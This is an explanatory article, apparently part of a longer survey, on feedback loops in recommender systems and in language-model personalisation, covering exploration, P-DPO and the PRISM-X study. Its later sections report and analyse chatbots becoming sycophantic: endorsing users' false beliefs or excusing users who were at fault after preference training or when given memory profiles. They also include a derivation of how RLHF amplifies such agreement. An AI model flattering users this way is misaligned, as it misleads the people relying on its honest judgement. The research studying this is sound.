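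The model combines this likelihood with a starting belief about the weights, called a prior. It differs most clearly from a model that ignores exposure when the app never displays an option. In an example with three topics, A, B and C, the prior gives each the same weight, and Ana chooses between A and C 15 times, picking A ten times and C five. A model that ignores exposure lowers B's estimated weight from 33% to about 6%, as though she had rejected it 15 times. The Dirichlet-Luce model leaves B unchanged at 33% and moves A and C to 43% and 24%. Çapan and colleagues prove that the estimated weight of any option that has never appeared, including one newly added to the catalogue, stays at its starting value.

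Çapan, Bozal and colleagues (2019), including three of the same researchers, tested the idea in simulations in *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops*. A simulated user made 10,000 choices, each between two of five options. When the system included the third-best option in every display, the model that ignored exposure overestimated the user's preference for it, but the Dirichlet-Luce model did not. In another run, the first 100 choices were all between the two worst options, and the Dirichlet-Luce system still learned to show the best two. The simulated users chose according to the model's own formula, so these runs show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence that real people choose this way.

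Readers may not choose the way the formula assumes. It makes the odds between two options independent of what else is on the screen. If the app adds a second, nearly identical politics story, the formula predicts that it will draw taps from science as well as from the original politics story, but most readers would probably just split their politics taps between the two. The model also puts everything on one scale, so it can't represent someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and it treats such a cycle as a draw. It also ignores each option's position on the screen. The model needs a full record of each display but no propensities. Exact calculation is generally infeasible, so the researchers approximate the answer by random sampling.

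### Correcting across rounds

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Karl Krauth, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, examines what goes wrong when developers pool the data from successive rounds of retraining and treat the rounds as independent. In its example, two film viewers both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to start with dramas, both rate them highly, so it keeps recommending dramas. The recommendations for the two viewers become homogenised, meaning more alike than their tastes.

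Krauth and his co-authors want to estimate how people would rate a film if it were recommended to them regardless of their earlier ratings. In their causal diagram, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the system's current estimates of everyone's preferences. It is therefore enough to weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would make that recommendation given its estimates at the time. The platform has those estimates, so it can compute the weights exactly.

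Many recommenders never suggest the same film to the same person twice, which means that the propensity drops to zero after the first time. The method gets round this by assuming that a person would react to a film in the same way in any round, so a rating from one round can stand in for the others. Suppose there are $N$ possible pairs of person and film, and the system makes one recommendation per round. By round $t$, a rating from round $s$ has the weight

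$$W = \frac{N}{N-s}\left[(t-s) + \frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\right],$$

where $p$ is the propensity the recommendation had in round $s$. Take 100 pairs, a rating from round 10, and a system that is now in round 20. If it had been five times as likely as a random recommender to suggest that film, the rating counts for 0.29 of a randomly collected one. If it had been a fifth as likely, the rating counts for 4.6. Plain inverse weighting would give 0.2 and 5. The adjustment shrinks as the log fills up, and once everyone has rated everything, all ratings count equally.

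In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, this adjustment reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier correction. In two other simulated environments, the adjusted system also predicted ratings better than the uncorrected one, but a system that learned from randomly chosen items was usually better still.

The results on homogenisation were mixed. In an environment built from real film ratings, feedback made different users' recommendations overlap more, and the adjustment reduced the overlap. In the other environment, the adjustment increased the overlap, and so did learning from random items. Similar recommendations therefore don't always indicate a feedback loop, and breaking the loop won't always make recommendations more varied.

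### What to show next

All these corrections depend on the app continuing to show both topics. A learner that tries each topic once and then always shows the one with the higher average can get stuck on the worse topic. Ana has a 0.6 chance of liking the politics story and a 0.3 chance of not liking the science story, so both happen 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. Politics then has an average of 1 and science an average of 0. Later dislikes can pull the politics average down towards 0.6 but never to 0, so the learner never shows science again. Ties after the first two stories can lead to the same result, which makes the total risk somewhat higher. Ana then likes about ten fewer stories per hundred than she would if the app showed science, while its predictions for politics look accurate throughout.

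The simplest remedy is to pick a topic at random occasionally. Suppose the app shows the topic with the higher average in 90% of slots and tosses a coin between the two in the other 10%, so the topic with the lower average gets 5% of slots. In the case that trapped the first learner, B's average will typically overtake A's after about seven more science stories, which takes about 140 slots. From then on, Ana likes roughly one fewer story in every 200 than she would without the coin tosses, because 5% of slots go to a topic whose stories she likes 10 percentage points less often. That loss is small when there are only two topics and she likes both fairly well. With thousands of topics, most of the random slots would go to topics that don't interest her, however much the app had learned.

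Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores more where the system's estimates are less certain. When the feedback is a like or a non-like, it works as follows.

1. For each topic, the app keeps a count of likes and a count of non-likes, both starting at 1.
2. These counts define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible like rates from 0 to 1. The curve is wide when the counts are low and narrow when they are high.
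3. The app draws one random rate from each topic's curve.
4. It shows the topic with the highest draw.
5. It adds 1 to that topic's likes or non-likes, depending on Ana's reaction, and returns to step 2.

After one liked politics story and one unliked science story, science still has a one in six chance of the higher draw, so the app can still show it. After the 90 politics stories and 10 science stories of the main example, the curve for politics is centred near 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the curve for science is centred near 67% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Science now has the higher draw about 70% of the time. If Ana goes on liking science more, the share of politics in her feed shrinks automatically. Parapar and Radlinski's elicitation method uses the same idea to choose questions.

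Thompson sampling also works well with the choice model. Çapan and colleagues draw a full set of weights from the Dirichlet-Luce model's current beliefs, display the options with the highest weights, and update after each choice. An option can be shown because people often choose it or because it has rarely appeared. In simulations with 50 options, shown five at a time, the displays came closer to the user's real favourites over 10,000 rounds than those of a strong competing algorithm. But as the system grows confident, the propensities of the losing options fall towards zero, which is good for the user but makes the log less useful for later reweighting.

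More random data does not always make a recommender more accurate. Xu and colleagues added growing shares of randomly collected ratings to one recommender's training data, using the public Coat dataset. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They suggest that some items the system had favoured, such as fashionable clothes, were popular for good reason.

### What exploration costs on real platforms

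Meta measured the drawbacks and benefits of exploration separately on Facebook Watch, its video service. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) found creators whom a user had never interacted with but who resembled the user's favourites. They chose among these creators by Thompson sampling, counting each video the user engaged with as a success. These exploratory videos received about 6% of impressions. Over four weeks, the researchers compared groups of users that differed in whether they saw exploratory videos and whether their recommendations came from a model trained on the resulting data. The models with and without this data had training sets of equal size. A "strong connection" means repeated engagement with one creator within a set period.

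| Saw exploratory videos | Model trained on exploration data | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% | No detectable change |
| Yes | Yes | No detectable change | +3.50% |

All figures are relative to users with neither. The 0.53% is the immediate loss in engagement from showing people less certain choices. The 0.28% gain was among people who had seen none of the exploratory videos, so the users who benefited were not the ones who bore the loss. With both, engagement was about the same and people formed more strong, lasting connections with creators. These connections correlate with later engagement, but four weeks is too short to show that the extra ones will increase it.

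An ordinary A/B test, which gives two groups of users different systems, can miss much of the benefit of exploration. If exploration in one group turns up a good video, the system learns about it and recommends it to the other group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this on a large Google short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that each group saw only its own share of the catalogue. One group had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had enough positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions it received afterwards. Within a week, 119% more videos had passed 100 positive reactions in the exploring group than in the other group. Over three months, 48% more had passed 10,000 and 54% more had passed 10 million.

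Su and colleagues separately tested whether users benefit from a larger pool of successful videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew with time and with the amount hidden. This measure is indirect because the platform predicts satisfaction from surveys. The experiment also removed videos, whereas exploration adds them, and the researchers acknowledge that the gains may level off as the catalogue grows.

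The same team put a form of Thompson sampling into the ranking system itself. The existing neural network turned each pair of user and video into a list of 128 numbers, $\phi$, and predicted whether the user would finish the video. The new system drew a random score around that prediction, with variance

$$\sigma^2\,\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi,$$

where $\Sigma$ accumulates the lists $\phi$ from past training data and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall amount of randomness. The variance is small when the system has seen many similar pairs and large when it has seen few. In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, positive reactions to fresh videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how fresh they were. Users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose too. So exploration need not reduce satisfaction even in the short run, at least on a service where people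 come for new material.

Platforms can also explore without meaning to. In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform tried to get users to go to bed by boosting clips in which celebrities told viewers it was late. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one of the clips had appeared. Among eligible users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

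Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. Routine data was too sparse to prompt an update, and the campaign supplied the missing data. They support this with evidence on how users' feeds changed afterwards. The experiment randomised the boost but not the recommender's later updates, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Even on their account, the system accurately learned what would keep people watching at 3 a.m., although the campaign was meant to get them to stop.

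### Why chatbots have the same gap

When people compare two answers to train a chatbot, a language model has usually written both. Suppose Ana would like one-sentence answers, but the model always writes five paragraphs. She can say which of two long answers is better, but no number of these comparisons will show that she would rather have a short one. A reward model trained on these comparisons will still score a one-sentence answer, but it has to extrapolate that score from judgements of long answers.

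Inverse propensity weighting is little help here because almost any particular long answer has a propensity close to zero. A developer could weight by a broad feature such as length, but only if the model sometimes varies it.

Developers can collect all the comparisons before training and never explore during it. This works if the comparisons are varied enough, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that developers then face the exploration problem when they gather the data. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that early systems that collected comparisons during training relied on the randomness in how a language model picks its words. This is a weak form of exploration when it only rephrases the same answer. Many newer methods add a bonus to the training objective for answers unlike those already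 in the data.

A Google DeepMind team measured how much the method of collection matters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters in four ways:

- In the offline version, the starting model wrote every pair of answers.
- In the periodic version, the team retrained the model after every 25,600 comparisons and used the new one to write the next pairs.
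- In the online version, the model changed after every 64 comparisons.
- The last version was also online, but it attached several small networks to the reward model to measure how uncertain the scores were, and used that uncertainty to choose which answers to compare.

The last version matched the offline version's results using fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. The gain comes from several changes, including a tweak that stops online training from collapsing, so it can't all be attributed to exploration. A larger reward model, trained on human judgements, made the choices and judged the final answers in place of people. It has one fixed set of scores and doesn't get tired, so the saving could be quite different with human raters.

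*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results as good as or better than standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Two of its methods, one of them a variant of Thompson sampling, favour pairs in which the system predicts a large difference in quality, because such pairs are good training material, which is a different aim from finding out what people want. If the system wrongly predicts that short answers are poor, it may often pair them with much better long ones, and how often the short answers win will depend on those pairings.

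### What the log has to contain

Most of these corrections fail if the platform stores only the reactions. For each screen or comparison, it needs to record:

- every option on display, including those the person ignored, with its position and, where possible, whether it came into view;
- the propensity of that display at the time, and the version of the model behind it;
- which options had no chance of appearing, for example because of a filter or a rule against repeats;
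- whether the slot was exploratory, and any manual boost or campaign in force;
- anything on the screen that could sway the reaction, such as a predicted rating or a "most read" label;
- the reaction and its time, with an explicit entry when there was none.

For a chatbot, the display consists of the request and both answers in the order the person saw them. The log should also record the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words and the rule that selected the pair.

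Propensities are the hardest of these to reconstruct afterwards. If the system chose by coin toss, engineers can look up the setting that determined them, but under Thompson sampling they depend on every count the system held when it chose. The practical way to record them is therefore to repeat the draw many times when the screen loads and store how often each option wins.

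## Fitting a language model to individual people

Suppose Ana also uses a chatbot and usually picks the shorter of two answers, while most other users pick the longer one. Standard training pools everyone's comparisons, so the chatbot learns to write long answers for Ana too.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons works like a majority vote. If 70 people in 100 always choose the long answer and 30 always choose the short one, the best-fitting model gives each person a 0.7 probability of choosing the long answer. That is off by 0.3 for the majority and by 0.7 for the minority, and the minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

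### Profiles, memory and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to put a profile of Ana in the prompt, the input text the model responds to. The profile can contain her age and job, preferences she wrote herself, or a summary of her past choices. This doesn't change the model's weights, and Ana can read and correct the profile.

Memory automates this by extracting details from Ana's conversations, storing them and adding them to later prompts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) built a simple version. They gave a model each person's conversations in chunks of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and had it update a profile after each chunk. Companies disclose little about how their products select which details to store.

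Personalised fine-tuning stores preferences as trained numbers. Training a separate copy of the model for every user would be expensive, so developers can train one shared model plus a small set of numbers for each person. This can capture tastes that Ana has never put into words, but she can't read or edit the numbers.

### The P-DPO objective

Li and colleagues' method, personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO), gives each user $i$ an embedding $e_i$, a block of numbers that the model processes before the request as if it were a few extra words. Training adjusts these numbers directly, so they don't have to match any real word.

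The embedding can take one of two forms. In the individual form, $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is a shared generic embedding and $o_i$ is the person's own offset. In the cluster form, $e_i = V w_i$, where $V$ contains a few shared blocks and $w_i$ contains the person's weight for each block. The cluster form needs far fewer numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so individual ten-token embeddings for 1,500 people would need about 61 million numbers. Ten shared blocks of the same length would need about 410,000, plus ten weights per person.

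For a comparison in which user $u$ chose answer $y_c$ over $y_r$, define

$$h_u = \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}.$$

This is the quantity inside ordinary DPO, except that the policy $\pi$ now also reads the user's embedding. It measures how far training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reads no embedding, so it is the same baseline for every user. Let $h_0$ be the same quantity when the policy reads the generic embedding. P-DPO minimises the average of

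$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\beta h_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h_0).$$

The term in $h_u$ fits the model to the person who made the choice, and the term in $h_0$ uses the same choice to fit a version for people the system knows nothing about. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and $\beta$ has the same role as in DPO.

Suppose Ana picks a short answer, and the model gives that choice a probability $\sigma(\beta h_u)$ of 0.8 with her embedding and 0.4 with the generic one. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is 0.11 + 0.46 = 0.57. Each term shifts the model in proportion to its weight times its remaining error, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the personal term and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the generic one. Ana's choice therefore shifts the generic version more, but the comparisons of everyone who likes long answers shift it back, whereas only Ana's own comparisons set her weights $w_i$.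 At $\alpha = 0$ the method reduces to pooled training. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing directly trains the generic version, which newcomers depend on.

In an early test, the researchers replaced the choices of ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The researchers had predicted this, because an empty summary is the shortest possible, and they count it as a success. But the training data contained none, and a real reader who likes brevity would not find an empty summary useful.

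### Choosing a style while the user is present

P-DPO needs a person's comparisons before training starts. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces CODuel, an algorithm that leaves the model unchanged and learns the person's preferences during the session. In the paper's example, a tutor has six possible prompts, each producing a teaching style such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. A student asks 24 questions, sees answers in two styles each time and picks one.

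1. It starts each new student from a prior, a mixture of preference patterns fitted to earlier students' sessions.
2. For each question it scores every pair of styles on how well the student should like the two answers and on how much the choice would help with the remaining questions.
3. It displays the best pair and updates its estimate of the student with the Bradley-Terry model.
4. If the prior has not been predicting students' choices better than learning each student from scratch, the algorithm sets it aside.

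The team measured regret, which is how far both displayed answers fell short of the student's favourite among the six. Some regret is unavoidable because the two styles must differ. On students and topics not used in its development, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret compared with showing random pairs. Learning each student's preferences from scratch removed 27% to 30%. A benchmark method given the best settings for each student in advance removed 81% to 85%.

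CODuel learns only from comparisons it selects itself, and a student who would prefer a style outside its six has no way to show it. A language model simulated the students. On 204 comparisons, the model's choices matched those of two authors 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors matched each other 70% of the time. The method assumes that preferences stay fixed during a session. Puech and colleagues also warn that the style a student likes may not be the one that teaches best.

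### PRISM-X: testing P-DPO on the people it was trained for

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised fine-tuning on real people. They trained models on the PRISM ratings from 2023, then in 2025 brought back 530 of the original participants, born in 52 countries. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- the generic Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings;
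- the same model after P-DPO, with the person's own embedding ($\alpha = 0.5$, ten shared blocks);
- a Llama model with a profile of the person in its prompt. The researchers randomly varied its size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the profile (demographics alone, or with the person's written wishes and a summary of their past choices by GPT-4o).

Participants had four conversations with each model: one on anything they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. For each topic, they typed an opening message, picked their favourite of the four replies, and kept talking to all four models side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's use.

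| Model | Picked first | Rating against generic | Weekly price against generic | Average first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | | | 306 characters |
| Profile in prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

The length given for the two fine-tuned models is an average across both. People clearly preferred both models to the generic one, including in the conversations about wellbeing. Fitting the model to individuals added little to this preference. P-DPO led pooled training by 1.46 points out of 100 in the ratings. Its lead was borderline in the first choices and undetectable in the final rankings.

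Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that pooled training already adapts to individuals indirectly. If people who ask about a topic tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer whenever the topic comes up. Scarce data is another likely reason, because each person had only a few PRISM conversations.

Putting the profile in the prompt worked worse than no personalisation, and using the larger model didn't help. This is weak evidence against profiles in general, because the researchers used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models. The demographic profile also used 175 tokens and the fuller one 581, compared with ten for the embedding.

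Participants also picked the reply that felt most personalised to them, and in 79% of trials it was the one they liked best. They may have thought a reply was personalised because they liked it, so asking users whether a chatbot feels personal is a poor test of whether it has learned anything about them.

Ratings and stated prices agreed on a person's favourite model 72% of the time. Behavioural measures, such as which model the person wrote to first and how much they wrote, agreed with the ratings and prices only 30% to 39% of the time. A developer who trained on engagement would therefore often have picked a different favourite for a person than one who trained on ratings or stated prices.

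### What people rewarded

Length explains much of the advantage. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked. After adjusting for length, the odds of picking P-DPO over the generic model fell from 1.46 to 1.14, and the odds for the pooled model were nearly even (1.02). Both were still rated higher than the generic model, P-DPO by 3.26 points and the pooled model by 2.54. The adjustment may remove too much, because the extra content in a longer reply can make it better.

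The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. They estimated how much fine-tuning changed each trait's score, and how much of a difference in rating was associated with one extra point on that trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per trait point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | +4.88 |
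| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

Multiplying across each row gives a rough idea of what the ratings reflect. The two fine-tuned models scored about 7 points higher on average than the other two. If the associations were causal, specificity would account for 2.2 of those points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Most of the explained gain would then come from specificity and length, but a good part would come from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. The scores all come from one grader, GPT-5.4. It gave nearly the same scores when run again, which shows that it is consistent but doesn't show that people would agree with it.

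Sycophancy rose with preference training in general. P-DPO had the highest average of the four models, but the table compares both fine-tuned models with the other two, so it doesn't isolate the effect of individual embeddings.

### One round of training is not yet a loop

Kirk and colleagues say their results demonstrate the feedback loop that makes chatbots sycophantic. The experiment supports two steps in that loop. Training on the 2023 ratings raised sycophancy, and in 2025 people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, but nobody then trained a model on the 2025 ratings.

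The trend might not continue in a second round. If both answers in a comparison flatter the user equally, the choice between them contains no information about flattery. People might also tire of flattery, so the 2.25 rating points per step may not hold at higher levels.

To show a loop, researchers would have to retrain the model on ratings of its own answers, collect new ratings and repeat this for several rounds. They would also need a control model, retrained each round on new ratings of the original model's answers. If sycophancy kept rising in the first model but levelled off in the control, the first model's own outputs would be the cause. Using the same participants throughout would help distinguish changes in the model from changes in the people.

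PRISM-X did find a faster feedback loop within conversations with the fine-tuned models. When a model's reply scored one point higher on sycophancy, the user's next message scored about 0.06 higher, and when a user's message scored one point higher, the model's reply scored about 0.15 higher. Both effects are statistically clear but small. Multiplied together, they imply that a one-point rise in the model's score would raise the score of its next reply by less than 0.01 through the user's message. Users rarely flattered the model, and 90% of their conversations got the lowest possible score.

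### What participants said they wanted

Participants had written a short statement in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. When they reread it in 2025, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Their habits had changed much more: daily use of language models rose from 5% to 32%. Just under half edited their statement, and most made only light changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

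The 92% probably overstates how stable these wishes are. Participants could see their old answer, which may have swayed them, as displayed ratings did in the experiment by Cosley and colleagues. People can also easily keep agreeing with a general request for honesty while changing their minds about length or tone.

The participants also rated six ways of personalising a model for usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that rely on deliberate input averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without it averaged 53. Written instructions scored 76, ratings of answers 73, full chat history 64, demographics 61, psychological traits 50, and facial expressions or eye movements captured by a camera 36. People rated chat history at 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control, which is a problem for memory features that draw on it. P-DPO learns from ratings, which people found more acceptable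 than most other sources, but the survey didn't ask how they felt about a profile they could not read.

### Simulated users as judges

Much research on personalisation uses language models in place of people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, written wishes and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations and ranked those.

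Both versions reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. However, the version that read real conversations put pooled training slightly ahead of P-DPO. Both were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o named the person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32% after holding its own conversations, against 25% for guessing. People's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

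Position also affected GPT-4o's rankings far more than people's. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the model listed last as best 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions as best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated users tended to discuss general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

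The simulation also misrepresented the feedback between users and models within a conversation. When real users became more flattering, the models did too, but when simulated users became more flattering, the models became slightly less so. A researcher studying flattery with these simulated users would have concluded that it corrects itself during a conversation.

These failures matter for the original evidence on P-DPO because Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers for 20 PRISM participants. P-DPO beat or tied with ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 cases, whereas the first choices in PRISM-X imply that real people would pick P-DPO over pooled training about 53% of the time. Unlike PRISM-X, the earlier test counted ties as wins and gave both models a written description of the user. Ten of its 20 participants were new to the model, which had no individual embeddings for them, so any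 advantage for those ten can't have come from learning their tastes. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o, but they need the same comparison with real people before we can trust their judgments about individuals.

### Memory profiles and agreement

Jain and colleagues studied what happens when a model has more information about its user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday requests, making an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was at fault in all ten. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile distilled from it. A reply counted as sycophantic only if nothing in it suggested that the user was at fault.

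| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No detectable change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

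The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalise the reply, which came with the profiles, had more influence than the information about the user. Consistent with this, how accurately a model understood a student's personality had no detectable effect on agreement, and unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers excluded the 38% of students' histories with which it produced gibberish. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

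Political explanations followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations from two of the models matched their own views, on a scale of 1 to 4. Context alone made no detectable difference to the ratings. When a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. Unlike agreeing that someone did nothing wrong, mirroring their politics requires information about their beliefs.

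### Advice and debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish a model's warmth from its epistemic independence, meaning how well it holds to its own judgement whoever the user is. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without an invented user profile, and used a language model to judge which reply showed more of a given quality. If the judge chose the reply written with the profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference.

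When users asked for personal advice, the reply written with a profile of the user was more emotionally validating than the one written without it in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models used the profile to suggest another way of seeing the situation. In a debate, where the user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the reply written with a profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. The researchers conclude that personalisation strengthens the model's independence when it acts as an adviser and weakens it when it acts as a peer.

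One model faced ten rounds of objections in longer debates and in disputes where the user argued for a short-term wish against a long-term goal. It gave way more often when the objections were built around the user's supposed personal experience, but a profile alone did not have this effect.

The finding about advice needs some caution. The researchers drew the profiles at random, and a reply that questions the user's framing because of invented personality traits isn't necessarily better advice. Kelley and Riedl acknowledge that real users might take a warm, hedged reply as agreement.

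Kelley and Riedl's results on moral judgement seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues. Both teams used posts from the same Reddit forum, but Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how the models assigned responsibility (50.3%). One difference is that they never told the models what to do with the profile, while the memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise. This again suggests that the instruction may be a cause, which developers could easily test by rewording it.

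### Which differences are worth fitting

People may still want different things, even though P-DPO produced only a small gain. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict which comments receive more votes in 45 Reddit communities and found that the communities reward different qualities. Scholarly forums favour long answers, support groups favour empathy, and forums about conflict favour sarcasm and directness. These are differences between groups, and one person may enjoy sarcasm in one forum and want empathy in another. Some of what looks like personal taste may therefore depend on the situation, which a model can often infer from the request.

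Individuals also differ in lasting ways, such as the preference for long or short answers that Chen and colleagues found in PRISM. Half of the returning participants asked, in their own words, for personalised guidance. The case for fitting a model to individuals is strongest for features like length, level of detail and tone, where the user is the best judge of what suits them and a mistake does little harm. It is weaker for questions like whether a claim is true or whether the user treated someone badly, because the user's approval is poor evidence that the answer is good.

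A single embedding or memory profile can affect all of these at once. If Ana asks whether she was unfair to a friend, her profile is a good reason to keep the answer short, but not to tell her she did nothing wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing a model's replies with those it gives without any context, so a developer could run Ana's question with and without her profile. If the verdict changes, the profile should contain a fact about the quarrel that explains the change.

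## How training enlarges a small bias in human feedback

In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings was followed by more sycophancy whether or not the model was fitted to individuals. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this can happen even when raters only slightly favour agreement. They study requests that convey a false belief, such as a question followed by the user's mistaken guess, and count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. The same mathematics applies to any other behaviour that appears in some answers but not others.

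### How reward reweights the starting model

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. We call $s = 1/\beta$ the optimisation strength, since a larger $s$ lets training move the model further.

Let $w = e^{sr}$ be the weight an answer receives, and let $g$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other. After training, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $gw$ divided by its average of $w$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ gives the theorem:

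$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}(g,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[w]}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't reward agreement itself, for example when agreeing answers tend to be longer and raters like longer answers.

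With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes simpler. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and other answers, then agreement changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Under weak optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 corrections have a reward of 0 and the other, an unusually clear one, has a reward of 3. A model that starts at 30% agreement goes to 49% at optimisation strength 1, 39% at strength 2 and under 10% at strength 3. If the rare high-scoring answer were a flattering one instead, stronger optimisation could turn a fall in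 agreement into a rise.

### From 30% agreement to 90%

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The optimisation strength is 5.

1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55–45 split means a reward gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20.
2. An agreeing answer therefore gets $e^{5 \times 0.20}$, or about 2.73 times the weight of a correction.
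3. The odds of agreement rise from 30/70, which is 0.43, to 1.17.
4. Odds of 1.17 correspond to agreement in about 54% of answers.

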